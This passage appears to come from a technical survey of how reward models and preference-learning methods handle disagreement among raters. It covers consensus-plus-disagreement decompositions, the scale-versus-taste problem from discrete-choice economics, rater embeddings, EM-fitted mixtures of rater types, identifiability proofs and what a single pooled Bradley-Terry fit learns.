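- The sensitivities average 1 over the raters, and the raters' likings for each trait average zero. A liking that the whole panel shares therefore belongs to the consensus.
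- Each trait is uncorrelated with the consensus across items. Any part of a rater's taste that runs along the consensus therefore counts as sensitivity.
- The traits are uncorrelated with one another and have a fixed size, the raters' likings for different traits are also uncorrelated, and the traits come in order of strength. This is bookkeeping, which stops the modeller from mixing two traits into two new ones that fit equally well.

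With these constraints, anyone who knows S can recover the parts in three steps. The consensus is the average of the rows:

μ_i = (1/K) Σ_k S_ki

where K is the number of raters. The sensitivity is the slope from regressing the rater's row on the consensus:

γ_k = Σ_i S_ki μ_i / Σ_i μ_i²

Subtracting γ_k μ_i from each entry leaves the disagreement, which the singular value decomposition splits into U and V. The result is unique, apart from the sign of each trait, if the average row has at least one nonzero entry and no two traits are equally strong.

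The decomposition can distinguish a rater who tosses a coin from the dissenter, who ranks the items B, D, A, C when the panel ranks them A, B, C, D. If the utilities are evenly spaced, both raters still have a sensitivity of zero, but the dissenter's entire row remains as disagreement, while the coin-tosser's row is all zeros.

The constraints also affect what sensitivity means. Suppose two raters both give accuracy a weight of 1 but give length weights of 0.5 and 1.1, and that accuracy and length are uncorrelated and vary equally across items. The consensus then gives length a weight of 0.8. Regressing each rater's row on the consensus gives sensitivities of 0.85 and 1.15, so the second rater appears about a third more sensitive because they put more weight on length, even though the two raters are equally noisy.

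### One expert and two generalists

Yu and colleagues illustrate the model with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. One rater is a coding expert and the other two are generalists. All three raters have a sensitivity of 1. The example has one trait, which the expert likes and the generalists dislike.

| | A | B | C |
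|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's disagreement | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's utilities | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's disagreement | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each generalist's utilities | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622, and each generalist does so with probability σ(−1.75) = 0.148. If all three judge the pair equally often, A wins a share of

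(0.622 + 0.148 + 0.148)/3 = 0.306

A pooled fit therefore ranks the answer with the bug first. More judgements from each rater reduce the standard error of this share, from about 0.02 with 100 judgements each to about 0.002 with 10,000, but they do not correct the ranking.

Rater-specific sensitivities cannot account for this disagreement. The expert agrees with the generalists that C is the worst answer and disagrees only about the order of A and B, but a single multiplier cannot reverse one pair without also reversing the other two.

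The decomposition's consensus also puts B first. Unlike a pooled fit, the decomposition keeps the expert's own ranking next to the consensus, where someone can notice it. No one can tell from the comparisons that this rater is the expert, because a rater who knew nothing about code and happened to like terse answers could have produced the same row.

### Tests on simulated and real judges

In simulations with eight items, four judges and one trait, Yu and colleagues found that the decomposition recovered the judges' utilities better as the number of comparisons grew. The pooled fit and the model with sensitivities alone converged to wrong values, and their errors were larger when the judges disagreed more.

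They then used four datasets in which AI judges compared the outputs of language models, including the one with 18 judges. They fitted each model to 80% of the judgements and predicted the rest. The table also shows accuracy on the pairs where the panel's votes were most evenly split. The pooled fit was always within 0.01 of the model with sensitivities.

| Dataset | Sensitivities | With disagreement | Sensitivities, closest pairs | With disagreement, closest pairs |
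|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| MT-Bench | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 18-judge dataset | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The pairs that split judges almost evenly are the most informative about whether judges are undecided or disagree with each other. If every judge were undecided about these pairs, no model could predict their choices much better than chance. On three of the datasets, a model given the judge's identity predicted about 70% of these choices correctly, so many of the even splits came from judges with opposite preferences. On the 18-judge dataset, including the judge's identity improved predictions only slightly.

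The researchers also added artificial noisy judges and measured how closely each method's new ranking matched its original one, with 1 meaning no change. With ten such judges added to Chatbot Arena, the decomposition scored 0.82, sensitivities alone 0.46 and the pooled fit 0.21. On the 18-judge dataset, the scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.12, so modelling disagreement did not help there.

### Whose consensus?

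Another simulation shows how much the results depend on the definition of consensus. Nine judges compared 12 items on a mix of coding tasks (65%) and maths tasks (35%). Three judges were reliable on coding and nearly random on maths, and six were the reverse. Item A was better at coding and item B was better at maths. The models had no data on whether each comparison involved coding or maths.

Yu and colleagues treat A above B as the correct ranking because A's utility, averaged over tasks and judges, is 1.14 higher than B's. In 50 runs, the decomposition put A first 48 times, the model with sensitivities 35 times, and the pooled fit never.

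But the pooled fit matches the votes. Under the simulation's settings, each maths judge picks A in 33% of comparisons and each coding judge picks A in 82%. Six of the nine judges therefore usually prefer B, and A wins only 49% of all comparisons. Averaging the judges' log-odds instead of their probabilities puts A ahead by 0.03. This is because averaging log-odds gives more weight to strong preferences, and the coding judges, though fewer, have stronger preferences than the maths judges.

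Enough comparisons would determine each judge's own row of utilities, but the consensus also depends on how the rows are averaged. Averaging utilities, averaging shares of wins (as a Borda count does) and counting how many judges prefer each item can give different winners from the same panel. The decomposition averages utilities, so a judge with larger gaps between utilities has more influence.

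This makes the consensus vulnerable to a single judge with firm preferences. In a stress test, Yu and colleagues added a judge who always favoured the bottom third of the candidates and who made about as many comparisons as the rest of the panel together. The Spearman correlation between the decomposition's new and original rankings was 0.17 on Chatbot Arena, 0.23 on MT-Bench, 0.62 on UltraFeedback and −0.33 on the 18-judge dataset. The decomposition preserved much of the ranking only on UltraFeedback, though the other two methods did worse on the first three datasets and about the same on the last.

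A real judge caused a milder version of the same problem. GLM-4.5-Air had the highest sensitivity to the consensus but also unusually large disagreement with it. When the researchers removed it from MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, the consensus changed, and Llama-4-Scout, which had looked like pure noise, appeared moderately sensitive.

### Scale and taste

Whether a judge with large gaps deserves more influence depends on why the gaps are large. The judge may care more about the differences between items or may make fewer errors. Write u_ki for the strength of rater k's preference for item i, in a unit that means the same for everyone, and α_k for the rater's precision, the inverse of the noise. Then

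S_ki = α_k u_ki

and comparisons reveal only the product. Asking again does not help, because repeated answers only measure the product more exactly.

The models with a single set of utilities avoid this problem by assumption. If u_ki is the same for all raters, their rows can differ only through α_k, so γ_k measures noise. Raters must then agree on the ranking, and every gap in utility must matter equally to all of them, since a rater who cared twice as much about everything would have twice the sensitivity. This assumption is reasonable when people judge which of two countries has more inhabitants, because the gap is a property of the countries, but it is much less safe when they judge which of two replies is kinder.

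Economists who study choices between products or travel routes have argued for years about whether scale (how precisely people choose) can be separated from taste (what they want). They usually describe each option by its attributes, such as time and cost, and give each person a coefficient for each attribute. In a random-coefficient model, the researcher chooses a distribution for how these coefficients vary across people and estimates its parameters from the data. Some researchers tried to separate scale from taste by writing a person's coefficients as αβ, where α is a random number and β is a vector of random tastes.

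Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), accept that people differ in scale but argue that a model cannot separate these differences from differences in coefficients. A person with a high α has large coefficients for every attribute, so differences in scale show up as correlation between coefficients. A model that lets the coefficients correlate freely already allows for this, as well as for people who really do care more about both time and cost. Adding a separate α may improve the fit, but the product of two random quantities has a more flexible distribution than either one alone, which could account for the improvement.

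They demonstrate this with 17,020 choices between two routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. The table gives log-likelihoods, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. A lognormal variable has a normally distributed logarithm.

| Distribution of time and cost coefficients | Without separate scale | With separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | −9,663.57 | −9,367.48 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,653.97 | −9,347.30 |
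| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.84 | −9,326.45 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.70 | −9,323.86 |

Apparently strong evidence that people differ in precision can depend on the distribution assumed for their coefficients. With correlated normal coefficients, adding a random scale improves the fit by 307 units for a single extra parameter. With correlated lognormal coefficients, the improvement is about 3 units, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. The extra scale adds no flexibility in this case because the product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal. Starting from independent lognormal coefficients, adding a random scale improves the fit by 136 units, and so does letting the tastes correlate, so differences in precision and correlated tastes explain the data equally well.

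Assuming that people differ only in scale can also distort other conclusions. Hess and Rose gave everyone the same relative tastes and let only the scale α vary. The fit improved by 1,121 units over a model in which everyone was identical, but the estimated value of travel time fell from 37.91 to 8.65 Danish kroner per hour.

In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) refine the argument by treating scale as one of several sources of correlation between coefficients. Some buyers of efficient appliances may like both rebates and cheap loans, which makes the two coefficients correlate positively. Others may dislike borrowing and therefore prefer rebates, which makes the coefficients correlate negatively. Differences in scale add another positive correlation. If the overall correlation is 0.3, the data do not show how much of it comes from each source. A model with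 ten coefficients has 45 correlations, and a model that attributes them all to scale represents them with one parameter. That parameter can also pick up correlation from other sources, so a significant estimate is not evidence that people differ in precision.

Hess and Train accept one weak test of whether scale is the only source of correlation among the coefficients. A researcher can fit one model with free correlations and another in which scale is their only source, using the same distribution for each coefficient in both models. If the restricted model does not fit significantly worse, scale may be the only source, or there may be too little data to detect others.

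The same ambiguity affects the decomposition into consensus and disagreement. Yu and colleagues note that γ_k could instead multiply the rater's whole row, so that

S_ki = γ_k(μ_i + Σ_l Ũ_kl V_il)

where Ũ_kl = U_kl/γ_k. For any rater whose sensitivity is not zero, the probabilities are the same as before. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a liking of 1 for some trait could be someone who responds weakly to the consensus and has a moderate taste of their own. In the alternative reading, the same rater is noisy about everything and has a liking of 2. The comparisons cannot decide between these descriptions.

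Ratios of tastes are safer, because α_k cancels. If one coefficient is for time and another for cost, their ratio is the value of time, the amount a person would pay to save a minute, however noisy the person's choices are. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that estimating these ratios directly only rewrites the same model, unless the researcher adds restrictions. A common restriction is that two quantities are independent, and its effect depends on which two are chosen. If the time and cost coefficients are independent, people who mind cost more have a lower value of time. If the cost coefficient and the value of time are independent, people who mind cost more also mind time more, just as they would if their choices were less noisy.

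A researcher needs other kinds of data to separate scale from taste. Hess and Rose suggest linking scale to observed characteristics or to a separate measure of how engaged a person was with the survey, though these may also pick up differences in taste. *Time Will Tell* (2018) proves that a researcher can infer from choices which option a person prefers, without assumptions about the structure of the noise, if response times meet a certain condition. Comparing how strongly different people prefer an option would still require a common unit.

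Absolute judgements can supply a unit for utility. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses a related problem, in which a reward model gives each response a mean and a variance that comparisons alone cannot identify. To identify them, it uses judgements of whether each response exceeds two different thresholds. If a response's utility is normal with mean m and standard deviation d, the share of judgements that place it above a threshold t is Φ((m − t)/d), so two thresholds give two equations for m and d. Applied to individual raters, the method would separate scale from taste only if the thresholds meant the same to every rater.

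### Embeddings of raters

Responses seldom recur in reward-model data, so a table of utilities is impractical, and the network has to compute the score from the response and some description of the rater. *PEBS* (2026) makes a small adjustment for each annotator by fitting a separate slope and offset to a shared score, and pulls these towards common values when an annotator has few labels.

Other methods give each rater an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns from the rater's choices. In PAL, as *LoRe* (2025) describes it, the embedding is a set of weights on a few prototype preferences. This resembles a row of U combined with traits that depend on the text. The original PAL stores the weights by user, so it works only for users in the training data. To test it on other users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicts the weights from a user's five most recent posts. *In-Context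 Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons.

Variational preference learning (VPL) also works from comparisons. An encoder network reads a user's past choices and produces a probability distribution over embeddings z. A second network computes a score r(x, y, z) for response y to prompt x. Training rewards correct predictions of the user's choices and penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal. The penalty discourages overfitting, but the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to give every user the same distribution.

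Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this often happens. They simulated users who each valued one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and chose the response with the higher GPT-4 score for it. With four types of user, the VPL embedding carried no information about the user at any of the three penalty strengths they tried, so the method became an ordinary reward model with a single set of preferences.

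Their remedy is to pair each user with an imaginary one who made the opposite choice every time. The imaginary user's row in the table of utilities is the real user's row with every sign reversed. They train the encoder to give the two users embeddings with opposite means and equal variances, which it cannot do if it ignores the choices. The next table shows how accurately each method predicted the users' choices, using a language model with eight billion parameters.

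| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| VPL with swapped users and other changes | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With two types, the VPL embedding varied from user to user but improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. An embedding can therefore differ between raters without capturing much that affects their choices. These simulated users also always chose according to the scores they followed, so all their disagreement came from differences in taste. With real raters, an embedding could reflect carelessness, precision or position bias as easily as values, and better predictions would not show which.

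## Mixtures of rater types

Giving every rater a separate set of utilities requires many answers from each one. A mixture model needs fewer because it assumes that raters belong to a small number of types. Raters of the same type share one set of utilities, but nobody observes which type a rater belongs to. If type h makes up a share ω_h of the population and gives item i the utility s_hi, a randomly chosen rater prefers item i to item j with probability

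P(i beats j) = Σ_h ω_h σ(s_hi − s_hj)

For the dataset of 18 judges and 45 chatbots, a mixture of two types has 89 free parameters (two sets of 44 utilities and one share), compared with 792 if every judge has separate utilities.

### Likelihoods with and without rater identities

Let p_hc be the probability that a rater of type h gives the answer recorded in comparison c. If the data include rater identities, the likelihood is

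L = Π_k Σ_h ω_h Π_(c by k) p_hc

The inner product runs over all of rater k's answers, because a rater has the same type throughout. If the answers are anonymous, each comparison has its own sum over types:

L = Π_c Σ_h ω_h p_hc

This second formula treats every answer as if it came from a new rater. The two likelihoods are the same if each rater answers only once.

Suppose that half of raters prefer the longer response with probability 0.9 on every pair, and the other half do so with probability 0.1. In anonymous data, the longer response wins half the time, just as it would if every rater chose at random. But a rater who chose the longer response on one pair chooses it again on the next with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. This correlation between one rater's answers is the evidence for types. It can only be seen when raters are identified, so the anonymous likelihood leaves it out.

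*MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of reward functions to ordinary binary preference labels and lets the mixture weights depend on the prompt. The types in such a model need not be groups of people, since one reward function may describe how most raters judge code and another how the same raters judge poems.

### EM for two types

The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation, with each rater's type as the hidden fact. Write ρ_kh for the membership of rater k in type h, meaning the probability that the rater belongs to that type given their answers. The steps are:

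1. Choose starting shares and different starting utilities for the two types.
2. For each rater, multiply the share of each type by that type's probabilities for all the rater's answers. Divide the two results by their sum to get the memberships (the E-step).
3. Set each type's share to its average membership over raters.
4. Fit a Bradley-Terry model for each type to all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by its rater's membership in that type (steps 3 and 4 are the M-step).
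5. Repeat from step 2 until the values settle.

For example, three raters judge the same four pairs, each with a long response (L) and a short one (S). The two rater types start with equal shares. On every pair, type 1 starts with a gap of 1 in favour of the long response, and type 2 with a gap of 1 in favour of the short one.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Membership in type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
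| Rater 1 | L | L | L | L | 0.982 |
| Rater 2 | L | S | L | L | 0.881 |
| Rater 3 | S | L | S | S | 0.119 |

A type 1 rater chooses the long response with probability 0.731, and a type 2 rater does so with probability 0.269. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so each choice of the long response (L) multiplies the odds that the rater is type 1 by e, and each choice of the short response (S) divides them by e. Rater 2's membership in type 1 is 0.731 after one answer, 0.5 after two, 0.731 after three and 0.881 after four. If the answers were anonymous, each would have its own membership, either 0.731 or 0.269, no matter how many answers there were.

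In the M-step, the share of type 1 becomes the average membership, 0.661. On pair 1, the weighted share of type 1 answers for the long response is

(0.982 + 0.881)/(0.982 + 0.881 + 0.119) = 0.940

which corresponds to a gap of 2.75. On pair 2 the share is 0.556, a gap of only 0.22. The gaps for type 2 become −1.86 on pair 1 and 2.02 on pair 2, so type 2 no longer prefers the short response everywhere. After the next E-step, the memberships in type 1 are 0.998 for rater 1, above 0.999 for rater 2 and below 0.001 for rater 3. This near-certainty is misleading, because the model has fitted eight gaps to only twelve answers.

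Some versions assign each rater entirely to the most likely type. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses such an algorithm, adapted from *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which learned a reward model for each group of users. Assigning raters this way exaggerates the differences between types. For example, if all raters judge a single pair by tossing a coin, grouping them by answer produces two groups that seem to disagree completely.

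EM may stop at a poor solution. For example, if both types start with the same utilities, every rater's memberships equal the shares and both types receive the same update, so they never separate. Analysts commonly run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

### What anonymous pairs can identify

Swapping the names of two types changes nothing in the data, so a mixture is at best identified up to relabelling. Strict identification means that the probabilities determine the shares and utilities, up to relabelling, whatever their true values. Generic identification allows exceptions that together have zero volume in the parameter space, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution are identified with probability 1.

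*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous comparisons of all pairs generically identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types if there are at least five items. With n items, two types have 2(n − 1) free utilities and one free share, or 2n − 1 unknowns, and the n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities each give one equation. Four items are too few because they give six equations for seven unknowns, while five items give ten equations for nine unknowns.

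Enough equations do not guarantee a unique solution, so the proof uses algebraic geometry. Let x_i and y_i be e raised to the utility of item i for types 1 and 2, with x_1 = y_1 = 1, and let p be the share of type 1. Each observed probability η_ij gives the equation

p x_i/(x_i + x_j) + (1 − p) y_i/(y_i + y_j) = η_ij

Multiplying out the denominators turns these into polynomial equations. The true parameters are one solution, and swapping the types gives another, so there are almost always at least two. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a polynomial system almost always has at least two solutions, and has exactly two at a single well-behaved choice of parameters, then it has exactly two at almost all choices. They therefore needed to check only one example, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type, 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, and a share of 0.3 for the first. Algebra software confirmed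 that this example has exactly two solutions. For each additional item, the new equations reduce to a linear system in its two weights, and this system almost always has one solution.

Their paper also includes a case in which anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish two populations. Each population has two equally common types of rater, and every item other than A and B has a utility of 0 for both types. In the first population, type 1 gives both A and B a utility of 2, and type 2 gives both a utility of −2. In the second, type 1 gives A a utility of 2 and B a utility of −2, and type 2 does the reverse. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so the comparisons cannot show whether the people who like A also like B.

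*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) argues that binary comparisons are insufficient, using a similar case in which two equally common types have exactly opposite tastes. That example rules out strict identification but is compatible with the generic result. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) had already shown that pairwise comparisons alone do not strictly identify two types.

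Identification also depends on which models are under consideration. If two types have opposite utilities and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of preferring an item with a gap of Δ is

0.8σ(Δ) + 0.2σ(−Δ)

If a fifth of raters have the opposite preferences to the rest, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers one item to another follows the Crowd-BT formula for a single type of rater with a reliability of 0.8. Without rater identities, we therefore can't tell this mixture from a population in which everyone reverses a fifth of their answers.

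With H types and n items there are Hn − 1 unknowns, so anonymous pairs cannot generically identify them with fewer than 2H + 1 items. Three types therefore need at least seven items, though seven may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues proved their result only for two types and left larger numbers of types to future work.

### Choices among three options and rankings

Asking raters to choose the best of three options can distinguish populations that give the same results in pairwise comparisons. Suppose one type of rater gives A, B and C utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and an equally common type gives them −2, 0 and 2. Choices between any two options then split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. In the extension of Bradley-Terry to three options, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to e raised to its utility. The two types together choose B 12% of the time and A and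 C 44% each, while indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics that covers any distribution of tastes, not just a few types. If utility is linear in measured features, one choice among three options from each of infinitely many people identifies the distribution. The features must vary freely around zero and be independent of tastes, and very extreme tastes must be rare enough.

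Rankings contain more information still. Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of every set of four items strictly identify two types, as do rankings of the top two items combined with pairwise comparisons. They leave strict identification of three or more types open. For full rankings of n items, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that strict identification fails with (n + 1)/2 or more types. Fang and colleagues report that generic identification holds for up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! types if there are at least six items. With ten items, generic identification therefore holds for up to 24 types, while strict identification fails with six or more.

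### Several answers per rater

With rater identities, three well-chosen pairs are enough to identify two types. Let d_a be the difference between the two types' probabilities of preferring the first item in pair a. Assuming that a rater's answers are independent given their type, the covariance across raters between the answers to pairs a and b is

C_ab = ω_1ω_2 d_a d_b

With a third pair c, C_ab C_ac/C_bc equals ω_1ω_2 d_a², and the other two differences follow in the same way. The shares come from the average product of the three answers' deviations from their means:

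M = ω_1ω_2(ω_2 − ω_1) d_a d_b d_c

Dividing M by the square root of C_ab C_ac C_bc gives (ω_2 − ω_1)/√(ω_1ω_2), up to a sign that depends on how the types are labelled. Once the shares and differences are known, the average answers determine each type's probabilities.

This derivation does not use the logistic curve, so it does not depend on the exact form of the noise. But it requires that the types disagree on all three pairs and that many raters judge those three pairs, which is rare in reward-model data.

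### Learning from finite data

Even when the parameters are identified, a reasonable amount of data and computation may not be enough to estimate them, a question that Zhang and colleagues leave open. Small disagreements between types are particularly hard to detect in anonymous pairs. Suppose that two equally common types have gaps of Δ + d and Δ − d. The probability of preferring the first item is then approximately

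σ(Δ) + d²σ″(Δ)/2

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Halving d reduces the effect to a quarter, so detecting it takes about sixteen times as many comparisons. For gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.720, compared with 0.731 if everyone has a gap of 1. Even if the average gap were known, it would take about 6,600 comparisons of one pair to separate these probabilities by two standard errors.

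The difference of 0.011 is also about as large as the gap between the Bradley-Terry and Case V curves after rescaling. If the noise is normal but the model assumes it is logistic, a mixture fitted to anonymous pairs may add types to correct the shape of the curve. Knowing that the failing cases have zero volume is of limited help in practice, because parameters close to a failing case are technically identified but give almost the same probabilities as other parameters.

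When the data identify each rater, the number of answers per rater determines how reliably the model can assign raters to types. Suppose the utilities are known, the two types are equally common, and their utility gaps are 1 and −1 on every pair. Each answer then moves the log-odds of membership towards the correct type by 0.46 on average, so about six answers typically bring the probability of membership in that type to 0.95. If the gaps are 0.25 and −0.25, this takes about 95 answers. The *MultiPref* dataset averages 136 untied judgments per annotator, which may be enough to assign raters whose types differ clearly, but many of these judgments will be on pairs where the types agree.

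### Types that reflect noise

A mixture can find separate types even when all raters have the same utilities and differ only in sensitivity. If half the raters have sensitivity 0.5 and the other half sensitivity 2, a two-type mixture fits their answers perfectly, with the second type's utilities four times as large as the first's. An analyst can check for this by centring each type's utilities on zero and testing whether one set is a positive multiple of the other. If it is, a model with common utilities and a separate sensitivity for each type will fit as well with n − 2 fewer free values. The types may then differ only in noise, or, as with individual raters, one type may care more about every difference.

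If sensitivities or tastes vary continuously, the best-fitting number of types tends to grow with the dataset, because each extra type describes the spread a little better. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend types as an approximation that is easier to interpret.

Even if there is only one type of rater, answers can also split when raters who see no difference between two items must choose one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in binary data reflects lasting differences between raters, hidden judgements such as "about the same", or both. Allowing ties, or showing the same raters the same pairs again, would help to separate these explanations.

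### A careless type

To account for raters who answer at random, we can add a type whose utilities are all equal to the mixture. This careless type gives every answer probability ½, so its likelihood for a rater with m answers is (½)^m. Its only free parameter is its share of the raters.

In the earlier example, suppose the starting shares are 0.45 for each of the two types with preferences and 0.1 for the careless type. Rater 2, who chose the long response three times in four, then has memberships of 0.79 in type 1, 0.11 in type 2 and 0.10 in the careless type. Distinguishing a rater with preferences from a careless one takes more answers than distinguishing opposite tastes. If a type has a gap of 1 on every pair and is as common as the alternative, one of its members typically reaches a membership of 0.95 after about 27 answers when the alternative is the careless type, and after about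 six when it is the opposite type.

The careless type suits raters who never read the question. For raters who are careless only some of the time, *RE-PO* (2025) gives each rater a reliability and uses EM to estimate whether each label is right. A model can combine the two approaches by giving each rater both a type and a reliability. Raters who always choose the first response need a separate type, with a strong position bias and equal utilities, because their answers are predictable from the order of the responses.

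When data are anonymous, a mixture model can greatly overestimate the share of careless raters. Two equally common types with opposite utilities together give every answer probability ½, just as careless raters do. If each type made up 30% of the population, the model could count them as a 60% share of careless raters. Knowing which rater gave each answer would reveal the mistake, because raters with real preferences answer consistently across related pairs.

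### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never lowers the maximum likelihood, so the maximum likelihood cannot determine how many types there are. A better test is to fit mixtures with different numbers of types to some of each rater's answers, estimate memberships from those answers, and predict the rest. If a third type does not improve these predictions, there is little reason to include it.

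*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) studies how to tell whether inconsistent choices come from mistakes or from multiple preferences. The method jointly minimises the number of preferences and the number of choices they leave unexplained. A model with too few preferences counts too many choices as mistakes, while one with too many preferences treats mistakes as deliberate choices. Liang shows that the method can recover the correct number of preferences, though the modeller must decide how many more choices another preference must explain to justify adding it.

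Chidambaram and colleagues used validation data from each group of raters to choose the number of types for two simulated datasets. Accuracy showed no clear trend as they added types, but the margin by which the model favoured the chosen response peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that. They therefore used four types for both datasets, although one had only three, so a number chosen for prediction may not match the number of groups in the population.

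### Mixture reward models

EM-DPO, a method by Chidambaram and colleagues, combines EM with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. EM-DPO trains one language model for each rater type and weights each rater's comparisons by the estimated probability that the rater belongs to that type.

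One experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 training users. Each user answered 32 questions according to the distribution of answers in their country. A randomly chosen alternative served as the rejected response. The table shows how often the best model for each country favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
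|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Clustering by embedding | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Known countries | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.779 |

Average accuracy was 0.730 for the single model and 0.735 for EM-DPO. Even models trained with the countries known averaged only 0.740, so a mixture had little room to improve. The researchers also picked the best model for each country using that country's evaluation data, which favors methods with several models. EM-DPO increased the average margin much more, from 1.03 to 1.38, but scaling up the scores can increase the margin without making the model's choices more accurate.

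Another experiment tested opposite tastes. Simulated users chose phrases that suited their personality, and each answered only once. Personalities 1 and 2 were exact opposites and each made up 30% of the users. Personality 3 made up the remaining 40%.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
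| EM-DPO, three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Known personalities | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

With pairwise comparisons, the method did little better than chance for the two opposite personalities, whose answers cancel exactly in anonymous data. Choices among three options improved accuracy, as the theory predicts, but it remained far below that of models trained with known personalities. Part of the improvement may also come from each answer containing more information, since choosing one of three options rejects the other two.

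Both experiments used simulated raters with built-in types, so neither could show whether human annotators fall into types, or whether types found in their answers reflect values rather than noise or bias.

A mixture also does not correct a bias that all its types share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, make this objection and instead give each annotator a feature bias within a single model. They simulated 60 annotators in three classes who, on average, favoured responses signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured signature from about 0.5 to 0.96, and their method removed 81% to 95% of the shift. A mixture could have recovered all three classes perfectly and still included the preference for those names in its estimate of response quality.

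## What a single pooled reward model learns from mixed raters

Most reward models fit a single score to everyone's answers, with no rater types or rater parameters. The harm this does depends on how the raters differ. Differences in sensitivity distort the gaps between items but usually preserve their order, while differences in taste can change the order, even with unlimited data.

### Raters who differ only in sensitivity

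Suppose that all raters share the utilities s_i and that a randomly drawn rater judges each comparison. The share of answers that prefer item i to item j is then

P(i, j) = G(s_i − s_j)

where G(Δ) is the average of σ(γ_kΔ) over all raters. Each of these curves rises with the gap and equals one half at zero, so G does too.

Let ŝ_i be the utility that the pooled fit gives item i. With unlimited answers and every pair compared equally often, the likelihood is highest when

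Σ_(j≠i) σ(ŝ_i − ŝ_j) = Σ_(j≠i) P(i, j)

for every item i, so each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Now let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − ŝ_j) over all items, including i itself. At t = ŝ_i, the term for item i is one half, so

f(ŝ_i) = ½ + Σ_(j≠i) P(i, j)

The function f is the same for every item and increases with t, so an item with more wins has a higher fitted utility. If item i is truly better than item k, it beats each of the other items more often than k does, and it beats k more than half the time. Item i therefore has more wins, and the pooled fit correctly ranks it above k.

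The pooled fit preserves the gaps less well. Near zero, the slope of G is a quarter of the average sensitivity, so the fit multiplies small gaps by about the average sensitivity. When the gap is wide, nearly all upsets come from the noisiest raters, and another unit of true gap adds only about the lowest sensitivity to the fitted gap. With equal numbers of raters at sensitivities 0.5 and 2, each added unit of true gap adds about 1.25 to the fitted gap near zero, but only about 0.5 when the gap is wide. This is why true gaps of 1 and 3 became 1.11 and 2.28 in the earlier example.

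Distorted gaps matter because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is that response's score and β sets the strength of training. Suppose a developer chooses β so that a true gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e. A true gap of 3 should then multiply the odds by 20, but the pooled gap multiplies them by only 7.9.

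The pooled model can even rank items in the wrong order if raters of different sensitivity judge different pairs, because G is then no longer the same for every pair. In the earlier example with one noisy and one sharp rater, the pooled fit wrongly put B above A. If the noisy rater also compares A with B, the fit puts A above B only when the number of these comparisons is at least 61% of the number for each of the other pairs.

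### Different tastes and the Borda count

When raters have different utilities, a single set of utilities generally cannot reproduce their pooled answers. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add along a chain, so for any three items

P(1, 2) P(2, 3) P(3, 1) = P(1, 3) P(3, 2) P(2, 1)

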